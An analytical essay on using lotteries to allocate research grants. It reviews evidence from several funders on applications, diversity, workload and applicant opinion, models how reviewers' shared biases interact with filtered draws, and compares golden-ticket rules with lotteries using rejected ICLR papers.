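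Publication is also an odd measure of success for a programme that looks for unusual ideas. A safe project can produce a paper that nobody reads, while the programme's value may come from three or four projects that turn out to matter. The publication rate would be 60% in both groups whether the jury or the lottery had picked those projects. Still, this is the only one of the six schemes that compares a jury's favourites with a random sample of the proposals the jury thought fundable, and the favourites showed no advantage.

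The British Academy has not yet reported on output. Its small grants last up to two years, and Margot Finn, one of its vice-presidents, said it extended the trial to 2028 partly because it needed longer-term results.

### Who applies and who wins

Funders have much more data on the people they support. At the British Academy, where applications nearly doubled, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications before the lottery and 19% after it. Their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. For Black and Black British researchers, the share of applications rose from 3% to 4% and the share of awards from 2% to 3%. The share of awards going to independent researchers and to people outside the "golden triangle" of Oxford, Cambridge and London rose from 85% to 87%.

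The lottery seems to have changed the awards mainly by changing who applied. Asian researchers' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications both before and after the lottery was introduced. A draw gives every entrant the same chance, so over many rounds the winners should resemble the pool of entrants. If the remaining gap is more than luck, it comes from the Fellows' decisions about who passes the quality threshold.

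The Academy's own figures have no control group, so applications might have risen anyway. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …*, therefore used the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships as a comparison. They subtracted the change in fellowship applicants from the change in small-grant applicants over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. They report about 500 additional applicants a year. Numbers rose at the research-intensive Russell Group universities and elsewhere, and rose disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers.

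This comparison makes the growth in applications the best-supported effect of any of the six lotteries, though it assumes that interest in small grants and in fellowships would otherwise have followed the same trend. It also can't separate the effect of the lottery from that of other changes made at the same time. The Academy wanted the new process to take less of applicants' time, and an easier form would attract more people with or without a lottery. Emond also works for the Academy. The comparison covers only who applies, so the figures on who wins still lack a control.

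Other funders did not see the same growth. Leeds received 35 applications in the round before its lottery and 32 in the lottery round. NERC received about 605 in both periods, but it limits how many applications universities may submit, so its totals are a poor measure of demand.

Women submitted one in six of the Volkswagen Foundation's successful proposals before 2017 and one in four afterwards, which was in line with their share of applicants. The foundation's evaluators, Dagmar Simon and Martina Röbbecke, attribute the rise to career stage. Early-career researchers benefit most from a draw and are more likely than professors to be women.

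However, the draw decided only about half of the awards. If women made up a quarter of the names in the draw and the jury had kept giving them a sixth of its own awards, their overall share would have been about 21%. Something else must explain the rest of the rise, such as luck or the growing number of women who applied in the later rounds.

Luebber and colleagues found that after StIL put a draw ahead of peer review, submissions from women rose by 10% and funded projects from women by 23%. If both figures are relative increases on the same basis, women's success per application rose by about 12% (1.23/1.10 ≈ 1.12). Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* reports an increase of almost a quarter in women's chance of success, but some of the extra awards reflect extra applications.

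The draw itself favors no group, so any gain beyond luck must have come from the reviewers who judged the full proposals or from a change in the kinds of people and projects that entered. StIL also funds university teaching, so its reviewers may have looked for different things than research reviewers do.

The most detailed work on bias is *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’*, an analysis by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body to which NERC belongs. In 2023 NERC replaced two older grant schemes with one that funds all proposals in the highest band and can draw lots among those in the band below. The analysis compares four rounds before the change with four after it. The gaps in award rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were all smaller under the new scheme, but chance could explain each reduction. Even if the change had made no difference, there was a one in eight chance that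 all three gaps would shrink.

The analysts then estimated how a different draw might have changed the awards. With a draw nearer the middle of the likely range, men's award rate would have exceeded women's by about 4 percentage points, compared with an actual gap of about 2. White applicants would have been about 12 points ahead of those from other ethnic groups, compared with about 9, and applicants who declared no disability would have been about 8 points ahead of those who declared one, compared with about 7.

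Those differences correspond to very few grants. About 60 applicants declared an ethnicity other than white, so moving one award from a white applicant to one of them would narrow the ethnicity gap by nearly two points. One or two awards would account for the difference between 12 points and 9. If the same proposals had been drawn again, the lottery might have appeared to have no effect on the ethnicity gap.

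UKRI also simulated wider lotteries and found that even a draw among every proposal that scored well enough to be fundable would have done little to close the gaps. A draw cannot undo bias in the banding that precedes it. The simulation result is more robust than the before-and-after comparison because the simulations used the same proposals each time, whereas the older and newer schemes also differed in other ways. For example, the older schemes made special provision for new investigators, and the share of applicants in their thirties fell from 30% to 24% after NERC removed it.

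NERC's applicants also changed in other respects. The share who declared a disability rose from 1.7% to 5.8%, and the share from ethnic groups other than white rose from 6.5% to 9.7%. UKRI warns that wider efforts to promote diversity, or changes in who was eligible, could explain these changes. The make-up of award holders did not change significantly, and women received about a quarter of awards in both periods.

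### How much work does a draw save?

The largest estimated saving comes from StIL, which holds its lottery before anyone writes a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues estimate that its procedure costs 68% less than a conventional competition with one stage of peer review, because more than nine in ten eligible applicants never have to write a full proposal. But the short first form attracts people who would never enter a longer competition. If the estimate assumes that they would all have written full proposals, it overstates the saving.

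Applicants save much less time when the draw follows review. Of the 126 New Zealand applicants who answered the survey by Liu and colleagues, 75% said the lottery made no difference to the time they spent on their application. Another 16% spent less time and 5% spent more. The median application took ten days.

Between 2013 and 2019 the council received 394 applications, and its panels turned down 308 of them. Of the 86 that reached the draw, 56 won. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money for every application that passed, so nobody lost the draw. Applicants therefore still mainly had to persuade the panel, and those who did had about a two in three chance of a grant.

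If every application had taken the median ten days, applicants would have spent a combined 70 days or so writing applications for each grant the council awarded. Liu and colleagues conclude that supporters of lotteries may have overstated the savings for applicants, which may appear only where there is little or no peer review.

Reviewers may gain more, since they can leave close cases to the draw. Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, report that Leeds needed 14 reviewers for its lottery round, compared with 20 in the round before, and that incomplete reviews fell from 15 to none. But Leeds also simplified the review for that round. Reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions instead of scoring ten criteria, and each application had two readers, down from three. The draw settled only one award, so the simpler review probably explains most of the improvement.

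### What do applicants think?

In the New Zealand survey, 63% of respondents considered the draw an acceptable way to award Explorer Grants and 25% did not. Only 40% favoured using it elsewhere, while 37% were against.

The overall figure combines two groups. Of the 2019 applicants, who answered before they knew their results, 74% found the draw acceptable. Of the applicants from earlier years, who already knew their results, 55% did. Within that earlier group, 78% of respondents who had won a grant found the draw acceptable, compared with 44% of those the panel had turned down.

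Winners were also far more likely to reply than applicants whom the panel had declined (61% against 24%). If those who did not reply held the same views as those with the same result who did, about 50% of all the earlier applicants supported the lottery. Only five people who had lost the draw took part. Three of them accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants, and none wanted one for other grants.

Many supporters accepted chance as long as the panel had first removed weak applications and the remaining ones were of equal merit. Ten respondents suggested that if other schemes adopted a draw, they should fund outstanding proposals outright and use the lottery for the rest. An objector asked, "Why not just use the rank?"

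Leeds funded its strongest proposals outright, but some applicants still disliked the draw. Excluding follow-ups to earlier projects, there were 26 applications. The reviewers rejected 14, funded the six that met all six criteria, and entered another six that met five criteria into a draw for the one remaining award. Twelve of 31 applicants answered a questionnaire. Seven said the lottery had not affected their decision to apply, while three said it had put them off, including one who almost didn't apply.

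One of the three wanted to know which AI model had performed the randomisation and how biased it might be. The randomiser was a short script that put the numbers one to six in random order. Some Leeds reviewers said the procedure made them more conscious of their power and that yes-or-no answers were too blunt.

The Volkswagen Foundation's grantees were much more enthusiastic. Of those who responded, 92% said that partial lotteries promote equal opportunities and 84% that they encourage applications for risky research. But all of them had received money from the programme. Simon also believes that the foundation's prestige protected the winners from stigma, and that winning a smaller funder's lottery might have carried more.

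About half of StIL's applicants preferred a draw followed by peer review to a conventional competition. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the British Academy's chief executive regards greater acceptance among rejected applicants as an unexpected benefit of the lottery. In New Zealand, by contrast, rejected applicants were the least supportive, although most of them had failed at the panel stage and never reached the draw.

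### The UK Metascience Unit's verdict

The most prominent sceptical judgment comes from the UK Metascience Unit, which has run lotteries itself. *A year in metascience (2025)*, published in June 2025, reports on the unit's simulations and trials of partial randomisation. It argues that the weight of evidence is "insufficient to suggest" that the method is "a highly impactful and effective tool", though the executive summary gives no reasons.

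In *Metascience comes of age*, an article for the higher education site Wonkhe, Coe argues that deciding which proposals enter the draw has its own inefficiencies and selection problems. He doesn't make clear whether this view is the unit's or his own. UKRI's analysis of the NERC scheme supports it, at least for bias, since the bands mattered more than any draw within them could.

Coe also argues that if one proposal scores 0.2 of a mark more than another, being able to rank them suggests some difference between them. He asks why a funder that dismisses a gap of 0.2 should not also dismiss a gap of one mark, or ten. This is much less persuasive, because any set of averages produces an order, even if reviewers choose their marks at random, so an order is not evidence of a difference in quality. A funder can also decide which gaps to dismiss by estimating how much the scores would vary with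 other reviewers, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does. Coe has a point only to the extent that small gaps carry some information, in which case a funder that ignores them gives up a little expected quality and needs some other benefit from the draw to make up for it.

The unit was more positive about distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. In its trial, this shortened the decision process by about three months. Each proposal also received enough reviews to show how the consistency of scores grows with the number of reviewers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine.

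That is close to what averaging out noise would produce. If the scores of any two reviewers have a correlation of r, the consistency of an average over k reviewers is

kr/(1+(k−1)r).

With r = 0.18, the formula gives 0.40 for three reviewers and 0.66 for nine. Adding reviewers therefore makes a funder's decisions more repeatable, which a lottery does not do. But the measure counts shared errors as agreement. Coe also objects that nine reviewers are exceptionally hard to find.

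Defenders of lotteries mostly make a more modest claim than the one the unit rejected. UKRI's analysts describe randomisation as a cheap and easy change that may spare panels some work. They add that its small effect on bias could become significant across a large portfolio of grants. Two months before the unit's verdict, the British Academy defended its own lottery as simple, transparent and fair to groups that conventional review may overlook. It also said it needed more time to study the research the lottery had funded.

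These claims are compatible with the unit's judgment, because a method that isn't highly effective can still be worth using for small savings. The growth in the Academy's applications may be a sizeable effect, but it also gives the assessors more proposals to read. Nobody has shown that the additional applicants do better research.

Some supporters of lotteries also acknowledge gaps in the evidence. Adrian Barnett co-wrote the New Zealand survey, which favoured wider use of lotteries, and is one of the academics analysing the British Academy's results. In a talk on research priorities, *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*, he lists as one of the top two questions whether a lottery would be fairer and more efficient without reducing quality. The Volkswagen comparison is the only result from the six schemes that bears directly on quality, and it cannot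 rule out a substantial difference.

### Were the funded ideas more varied?

None of these results measures how varied the funded ideas were, which is the most serious omission for a funder worried about correlated judgment. The Volkswagen Foundation introduced its draw partly to address this problem. Bischler describes less experienced jurors who follow senior members' votes instead of arguing for their own choices, and reviewers who lean towards consensus or see every proposal through their own discipline. But the outcomes the foundation reports are publications, patents and the make-up of the grantees, none of which would show whether the draw had countered these tendencies.

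The nearest evidence is the opinion of people who know the programme well. Many Volkswagen grantees believed that a draw gives a better chance to subjects with few representatives on the jury and leads to a wider range of topics and methods. In Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial*, Simon similarly argues that jurors often come from large disciplines such as the life sciences and engineering and have little appreciation of smaller fields. Their account of how a lottery might help is plausible, but nobody has checked it against the proposals.

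Thomas and colleagues suggest that a larger and more diverse pool of applicants could broaden the "diversity of ideas" in research. The connection is uncertain because researchers may share every characteristic that funders record and still disagree about the basic assumptions of their field, or differ in ethnicity but propose almost the same project after training in the same department.

Funding researchers have begun to consider broader measures. *Randomisation in funding allocation* (Stafford, 2025) includes "project innovation / conservatism" in a list of candidate outcomes that all lottery trials might report in a standard way. Slides from April 2026 by Stafford, who leads a programme of funding experiments at the Research on Research Institute, point to a public catalogue of lottery trials. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and Hind, 2023)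 discusses how randomised trials of lotteries are costly and need large samples, so better measures will not remove the problem of small numbers.

A useful first check could use the existing Volkswagen projects, without a new trial. Readers who did not know which projects came from the draw could classify each one by topic, method and main assumptions. Researchers could then compare the variety among the drawn projects with the variety among the jury's choices. If the jury's choices varied less, that would be direct evidence that its shared preferences had narrowed what the foundation funded.

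## Does a lottery correct errors that reviewers share?

The usual argument for a lottery is that reviewers give the same proposal different scores, so its rank near the funding line is largely luck, and an open draw would be a cheaper and more honest way to decide. When judgment is correlated, reviewers agree too much, and a proposal they all dislike never enters the draw.

If reviewers shared an error, their agreement would not show that a proposal was weak. Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, compares such reviewers to rulers with the same faulty markings.

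Avin also describes an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who used keywords assigned by an independent librarian to measure how much each proposal differed from known work in its area. Novelty made reviewers' scores more biased but left reviewers' uncertainty roughly constant.

Shared errors are a problem for lotteries that choose their pool by the spread of the scores, as the Swiss method does. If reviewers are unsure about a novel proposal, its range widens and may reach the funding line. But if they all mark it down, it gets a low score with an ordinary range, and the funder rejects it without a draw.

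### Drawing from a filtered pool

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and can afford 20. Thirty of the proposals are unconventional. They are as good on average as the other 70, but the reviewers share a prejudice against them and pass only 6, along with 42 of the conventional ones. The funder then draws 20 of these 48 at random, so it supports 6 × 20/48 = 2.5 unconventional projects on average. If the reviewers had passed 63 conventional and 21 unconventional proposals, the average would be 21 × 20/84 = 5. With no filter, it would be 6, or 30% of the 20 grants.

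Comparing this with an ordinary ranking also requires assuming that the scores of both kinds of proposal follow bell curves of the same width, and that the prejudice lowers every unconventional score by the same amount. To produce the pass rates of 60% and 20%, that amount must be about 1.1 standard deviations. The top 20 proposals would then include only 1.3 unconventional ones on average.

| Method | Conventional proposals in the draw | Unconventional proposals in the draw | Unconventional projects funded | Chance for a conventional proposal | Chance for an unconventional proposal |
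|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 20 | no draw | no draw | 1.3 | 27% | 4% |
| Draw after a strict filter | 42 | 6 | 2.5 | 25% | 8% |
| Draw after a looser filter | 63 | 21 | 5 | 21% | 17% |
| Draw with no filter | 70 | 30 | 6 | 20% | 20% |

The draw after the strict filter nearly doubles the number of unconventional projects because the reviewers' prejudice no longer affects the choice among the 48 proposals that pass it. But the draw closes only about a quarter of the shortfall, since the filter excludes 24 unconventional proposals.

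A larger pool does not necessarily help. If the reviewers passed all 70 conventional proposals and 10 of the unconventional ones, the draw would still fund 10 × 20/80 = 2.5 unconventional projects. The result depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which is three to one in both cases. Lowering the threshold usually narrows that ratio, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. On the bell-curve assumption, a threshold low enough to pass 80 proposals would pass about 63 conventional and 17 unconventional ones, and the draw would fund 4.3 of the unconventional ones. To fund 5 from a pool of that size, the reviewers would also have to become less prejudiced.

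In NERC's scheme, the draw could not undo bias in the banding. According to UKRI, it could not have helped applicants under 30, because none of them ranked high enough to enter it, though fewer than five had applied.

### Two funders with the same preferences

Suppose that two funders, each with 20 awards, rank the 100 proposals identically. Both choose the same 20. If they instead draw independently from the 48 that passed, they can expect to agree on about 8 (20 × 20/48) and fund about 32 different projects between them. Independent lotteries therefore considerably increase the variety of projects funded in a field that depends on a few like-minded funders.

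However, only about four of those 32 projects would be unconventional, and no number of funders drawing from the same pool could support more than the six unconventional projects that passed. Similarly, in the variance formula, adding judges never removes the error they share. The two funders could also spread their money without a lottery. If one took the top 20 projects in the ranking and the other took the next 20, they would support 40 different projects, again including about four unconventional ones.

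### The price of a looser filter

In an equal draw, the expected value of an award is the average value of the proposals in the pool. A looser filter therefore raises the expected value only if the proposals it adds are better on average than those already there. In the example, loosening the filter adds 36 proposals to the original 48. If each of the original 48 is worth one unit and 35 of the added proposals are worth nothing, the remaining one must be worth 36 units to keep the expected value the same.

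Philosophers of science disagree about whether such rare successes justify the cost. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* contrasts the views of Michael Polanyi and Donald Gillies. Polanyi accepted that peer review would sometimes reject a good original project, because he thought it more important to keep out implausible work. Gillies argues that losing a rare, highly original success does far more harm than occasionally funding research that leads nowhere.

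The answer also depends on how well reviewers can recognise good work. Works in Progress' *We don't know how to fix science* points out that if they can, a lottery will fund less of it. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* concludes that peer review predicts future impact substantially better than chance, especially for the most influential papers. Fang and Casadevall are more pessimistic, based on grants awarded by the US National Institutes of Health. An earlier analysis of more than 130,000 applications had found that scores correlated with later productivity. Fang, Casadevall and a colleague reanalysed only the grants that had scored in the top 20%, and found that the scores predicted productivity barely better than chance.

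These findings are compatible if, as supporters of lotteries claim, reviewers can recognise sound proposals but cannot rank them. That would support a draw among high-scoring proposals but not removing the filter. It would not show that the filter is fair to unconventional work, because the reanalysis covered only projects that reviewers had already liked enough to fund.

A looser filter is more dangerous where research can do harm. In the example, a newcomer that did 36 units of damage would cancel out the exceptional success. Avin (2018) suggests annual reports and spot checks for winners who waste their grants, but monitoring may come too late to prevent serious harm. A funder can reduce this risk by keeping a strict safety check and relaxing only its standard for how promising a project must be.

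A lottery also has a political drawback. Egger, who was president of the Swiss foundation's research council, suggested in *Random selection for science funding* a draw only among good proposals that the foundation's budget could not cover. Even so, Egger warned that the draw might make the foundation seem unwilling or unable to assess all its applications.

Even so, a funder might accept fewer expected successes in return for a lower risk that every project fails. Suppose all the conventional projects rest on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each has a 40% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each unconventional project has only a 5% chance of success, but independently of the others. Moving from the strict filter to the looser one would lower the expected number of successes from about 3.6 to 3.3 and cut the chance that all 20 projects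 fail from 44% to 39%.

### The case for drawing lots

Avin's simulation offers the most direct support for using chance against shared error. It represents possible research projects as points on a landscape, with similar projects close together and more significant ones higher up. When scientists finish a project, they try to move to the highest neighbouring point, and a central funder decides who receives another grant. Each discovery makes similar work less valuable, but a major one can also make a new area more valuable.

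Peer review in the simulation relies on a single estimate of each project's merit, based on the results of similar past projects, so in effect all the reviewers have the same blind spots. On large landscapes, funding with a random element produced significantly more valuable knowledge than peer review. Avin's explanation is that exploration matters more when much of the landscape is unknown, and peer review favours people who build on familiar work.

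The simulation leaves out most of the reasons for a quality filter, because all its scientists are equally able and complete their projects successfully. It shows that a lottery can outperform a panel with a shared blind spot when the applicants are competent, but a funder can't use it to decide how much incompetent or harmful work to risk.

For real funders, Avin (2018) proposes a filter with as few requirements as possible. Applicants would meet public minimum criteria and submit a short project description. A panel would then classify each proposal as having high, medium, low or unknown merit, based on its resemblance to past work. The funder would award grants to the high group, reject the low group and draw lots among the rest. The "unknown" category matters most for correlated judgment, because it lets unfamiliar proposals enter the draw without requiring the panel to like them.

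The difficulty is that reviewers must recognise when they lack the knowledge to judge a proposal. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers gave novel work lower scores but were no less certain about it. Avin acknowledges that a radically new proposal may at first look incomprehensible or incompetent, so the panel could easily call its merit low instead of unknown.

Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, thinks that screening will defeat the purpose of Avin's design, because experts often perceive unorthodox ideas as low in quality and have too little time during screening to examine that impression. Roumbanis cites Veugelers and colleagues, who found a major penalty against risky proposals in the European Research Council's grants for early-career researchers. They attributed it partly to the first stage, when panel members sift many applications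 using only a short summary and a CV. Avin's short descriptions could encourage the same hurried judgment.

Roumbanis would abolish research proposals. Governments would give most of the money directly to universities for their staff and distribute the rest by an unfiltered lottery. But universities would still decide whom to hire, and Roumbanis accepts that hiring depends on the tastes of established academics. Shared tastes could therefore influence appointment committees instead of grant panels. The effect might be weaker if many universities decided independently, but not if they all valued the same kind of work.

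Fang and Casadevall's proposal is much more limited. If a funder can afford 10% of applications, they suggest drawing from roughly the top 20–30%, or two to three proposals per award. This is about as selective as the strict filter in the example, which enters 48 proposals in a draw for 20 awards. Much of their argument concerns the power of individual reviewers. When money is scarce, one hostile reviewer can sink a proposal, and a draw reduces the influence of small differences between high scores. They also expect a lottery to help new areas of research by ending favouritism towards established fields that are better represented on panels. However, it would help only new work that the same panels had already placed near the top.

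A lottery may do more by changing what researchers propose. Valdivia (2021), in *A Lottery for the Republic of Science*, argues that applicants will take more risks if they know that bold and safe projects have the same chance once they pass review. In the table, a conventional proposal is about six times as likely to be funded as an unconventional one under the ranking, but three times as likely in the draw after the strict filter, so the incentive to play safe is weaker but still strong.

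If more people responded by submitting unconventional work, the effect could be large. Suppose unconventional proposals rose from 30 in every 100 to 50. With the same pass rates as before, the strict filter would admit 30 conventional and 10 unconventional proposals, and the draw would fund five of the unconventional ones, as many as under the looser filter with the original applicants. However, Valdivia expects only a marginal increase in risk-taking, and the British Academy's rise in applications doesn't show whether applicants' ideas were bolder.

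### Choosing variety deliberately

A funder that knows its reviewers are prejudiced can correct the prejudice directly. In the example, it could add 1.1 standard deviations to each unconventional score and then fund the top 20 proposals. On average, it would fund 14 conventional projects and 6 unconventional ones, the same numbers as in an unfiltered lottery, but they would be the best-rated fifth of each group. The correction keeps whatever useful information the scores contain, which an equal draw ignores along with the prejudice. This is a practical case of the earlier proof that a funder with a complete and trustworthy model never needs chance.

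A quota is simpler because it does not require an exact estimate of the prejudice. Reserving six awards for unconventional work guarantees six such projects in every round. The draw after the strict filter funds 2.5 on average, and it funds one or none in about one round in five. Supporters of lotteries also propose deliberate choices of this kind. Fang and Casadevall suggest a separate draw for new investigators and would let programme officers support important fields that had been unlucky in the draw. Valdivia suggests separate pools for different themes.

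A funder can also change what the filter rewards. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that a scientific board for the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme screens anonymised applications for plausibility and fit with the programme's definition of high-risk, high-reward research. This should reduce the penalty for unusual ideas, but the board may still find an idea implausible because it conflicts with assumptions all its members share.

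Bedessem (2019), in *Should we fund research randomly?*, objects more broadly that funders should improve evaluation rather than give up on it by using a lottery. Bedessem argues that few projects are so isolated that nobody can judge their interest, because research in one area usually depends on methods and questions that matter in others. For example, in their 1941 work on genes and enzymes, George Beadle and Edward Tatum grew mould in media that lacked certain vitamins, and their choice of vitamins also made the work useful to food companies. Bedessem therefore favours decentralised evaluation over judgment by a single central panel. Decentralised evaluation could bring in people whose errors differ, although a famous success shows little about how often outside judges would recognise a good project in advance.

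A funder can act against a bias it has detected, but other biases may remain undetected (Avin 2018). A quota also requires someone to define the favoured category, and applicants may learn to describe ordinary projects so that they fit it. If the panel fills six reserved places from its own ranking, it will choose the same six unconventional proposals that passed the strict filter, and the other 24 will still receive nothing.

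Outside evidence can help when a funder can't detect a shared error from its own scores. Goldberg and colleagues suggest using controlled experiments to estimate roughly how prejudiced reviewers are against original ideas, then widening the proposals' score ranges to match. For example, a novel proposal might have a range of 3.7 to 4.3, below a funding line of 5.0. If experiments suggested that reviewers took up to a point off novel work, the funder could extend the top of the range to 5.3, which would put the proposal in the draw. The funder would then use chance only for the part of the correction it can't determine.

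Random awards can also help reveal a bias. Barnett (2016) points out in *Funding by lottery* that a lottery gives a funder ideal data on the effects of its funding, though meaningful differences might take a decade or more to appear. To test a filter that reviewers share, the funder would have to enter some proposals that the filter rejected, since a draw among those that passed gives no information about the rest. The funder could limit the cost by funding only a few rejected proposals that had passed a safety check, but the evidence would then accumulate more slowly.

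A lottery is therefore most useful when a funder suspects a prejudice but can't identify or measure it, and when a failed project wastes little more than its grant. Avin (2018) advises against a lottery for research that must answer a specific question quickly, and for fields so well explored that experts can already see the promising options. In an intermediate case, a funder knows that unconventional work is undervalued but not which unconventional proposals are good. It could then reserve six awards for that work and draw the winners at random from all the unconventional proposals that are competent and safe. The quota would correct the known prejudice, and the draw would keep the panel from filling the reserved places with the proposals closest to its own views.

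## Do rules that back a lone supporter do better than a lottery?

A lottery gives no weight to a reviewer's good reasons for thinking one of the entered proposals exceptional. Some funders instead let one person's enthusiasm decide an award. This could correct an error that most reviewers share, but only if someone involved in the decision doesn't share it.

### Tickets, programme managers and regrantors

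A golden ticket is a vote that lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the panel would reject. The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, has used one since 2017 in Villum Experiment, a programme for risky ideas in the natural and technical sciences. The foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* describes how 21 reviewers with no connection to Danish research institutions rate anonymous proposals. Three reviewers rate each proposal, and the reviewers never meet. Each reviewer may cast one "decisive vote", and the foundation "strives to grant" every application that receives one. The vote doesn't guarantee funding, because the foundation still checks applicants' CVs and its board makes the final decision. In 2025 the foundation also began drawing lots among short expressions of interest before inviting full proposals.

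The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has considered golden tickets for several years. Erwin Gianchandani, head of its technology directorate, told Science|Business that when panels decide by consensus, there is sometimes "a certain regression to the mean", so proposals that divide opinion lose out. The foundation's 2027 budget request proposes trials across all of NSF, according to Wang, and would cut NSF's funding by 54%, according to Zhang (2026). COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* describes a pilot under way in the technology directorate, but Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, knew of no public report on NSF's progress as of October 2025.

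Other funders give one person more than a single vote. At ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, programme directors choose projects without needing a panel's agreement. Regranting gives several individuals their own budgets, which they can award without a committee's consent. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that closed when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, ran a regranting scheme, and Manifund started its own in 2023.

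How much these rules help depends on how correlated the judges' votes are. Suppose each of five judges has a 10% chance of supporting a good but unconventional proposal. The table shows the proposal's chance of funding under three rules. At a correlation of 0.5, the judges all vote the same way half the time and independently the other half.

| Correlation between judges' votes | Majority of five must agree | One manager decides alone | Any one of five can fund it |
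|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 10% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

One supporter is much easier to find than three when judges are independent, but when judges are perfectly correlated there are no lone supporters, and all three rules give the same result. Regranting therefore needs regrantors who see things differently, but a donor who picks people it trusts may well pick people who think alike.

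If each judge also has a 10% chance of supporting a hopeless proposal, the rule helps that proposal just as much. Backing lone supporters improves the choice of projects only if they turn up more often for good proposals than for bad ones.

### What can one high score add to an average?

Take two proposals, one with scores of 8, 4, 4 and 4 and the other with four 5s. Both average 5. If each score y_j is the proposal's true quality q plus an independent error, and all the errors come from the same bell curve, the first proposal's 8 is no reason to prefer it. The probability of a set of n scores depends on the sum of (y_j − q)², which splits into two parts:

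Σ(y_j − q)² = Σ(y_j − ȳ)² + n(ȳ − q)².

Only the second part contains q, and it depends on the scores only through their average, ȳ. Once the funder knows the average, the gap between the 8 and the 4s adds no information about quality. A golden ticket for the first proposal would therefore reward it for a random error in its favor.

Adding the same error to every reviewer's score does not change this, because the gaps between the scores stay the same. A lone supporter's score deserves more weight than it gets in the average only if the supporter knows something the others don't or doesn't share their prejudice.

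That may happen most often with novel work. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) notes that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so funders that use a simple average are less likely to support them. But Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about as much over novel papers as over conventional ones.

### A test on 10,625 rejected papers

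Wang tested the idea on papers that the machine learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. ICLR publishes the scores of rejected papers, so Wang could follow them up. The main analysis covers 10,625 rejections with at least two scores and leaves out 2020, when reviewers used an unusual scale.

Wang ranked each year's rejected papers by each of four rules and selected the top papers from each ranking. At the largest budget, Wang selected 10% as many papers as the conference had accepted, or 686 in all. The outcome was a paper's citation percentile among that year's submissions, based on citations over a two-year window. Wang compared each rule with the average result of drawing the same number of rejected papers at random.

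| Rule | Papers ranked first | Difference from lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | Highest average score | +6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest score | Best single review | +5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Score variance | Most disagreement, in either direction | +1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Minority support | Top score furthest above the second, after adjustment | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

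Minority support is the rule designed to resemble a golden ticket. It takes the gap between the two highest scores and adjusts it for the panel mean and the number of reviewers. Ranking by panel mean selected papers that were 7.75 points higher on average (4.35 to 11.09) than those selected by minority support. Even ranking by variance, which favours papers with one fierce critic as much as those with one champion, beat minority support by 3.02 points (0.51 to 5.98).

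Minority support did about as well as the lottery. Wang counted two rules as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lay within five points of zero, and the interval ran from −3.30 to 0.63. Wang chose the five-point margin after looking at preliminary results, and minority support would not have counted as equivalent with a margin of three points. When the budget was 5%, it did not meet the five-point margin either.

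In a separate comparison, closer to the example of the 8 and the 4s, Wang paired papers from the same year with the same number of reviewers and the same average score. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it at or above the level needed for acceptance. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the one with the supporter ranked 0.17 points higher (−2.60 to 2.76). Having a supporter seems to have predicted little or nothing beyond the average score.

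The highest-score rule also relies on a single enthusiast, and it clearly beat the lottery. But papers with one very good review tended to have good averages too, and the gain disappeared after Wang adjusted for the average (−1.29, with an interval from −3.42 to 1.23). Golden tickets might therefore beat a draw from all the rejected work if reviewers used them on whatever they scored highest, but a funder could expect much the same benefit from funding the runners-up.

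### From papers to proposals

ICLR's reviewers read finished papers, whereas grant reviewers must forecast what a project will find, so a lone expert's private knowledge could matter more for grants. Authors can also publish a rejected paper elsewhere, while a rejected grant may mean that the research never happens. Wang's results therefore concern how well scores predict citations and don't measure what funding would achieve.

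Nobody in the study cast a golden ticket, either. An ICLR reviewer can give high scores to several papers, but a Villum reviewer has only one decisive vote and must choose where to use it. Wang acknowledges that this choice might draw on information missing from the scores.

The missing citations look like a smaller problem. Wang could verify later citations for 69.8% of the rejected papers. The records are nearly complete up to 2021 but cover only 55% to 61% of each later year. If the untraced papers could have had any outcome, minority support might be anywhere from 31 points worse than the lottery to 30 points better. Under three milder assumptions, it was 0.7 to 1.5 points worse. Restricting the analysis to papers up to 2022 raises coverage to 85.9% and widens the panel mean's lead over minority support to 11 points, so minority support did no better with more complete data.

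The study's lottery is also weaker than most funders' lotteries because it drew from every rejected paper, with no quality threshold. Wang's figures allow a rough comparison with a stricter draw, in which a funder has places for only 1% of the number accepted and draws lots among the top-ranked rejections, a group equal to 10% of that number. The expected result is the group's average, which was 6.63 points above the unfiltered lottery. Filling the same places from the very top of the ranking gained 10.69 points over the unfiltered lottery, but with an interval from 2.73 to 15.98. The panel mean is clearly informative across the whole rejected pool, but its advantage over a draw among the near misses is uncertain. Minority support gained 3.77 points for the same number of places, but its interval, from −6.62 to 10.35, is too wide to rank it against either method.

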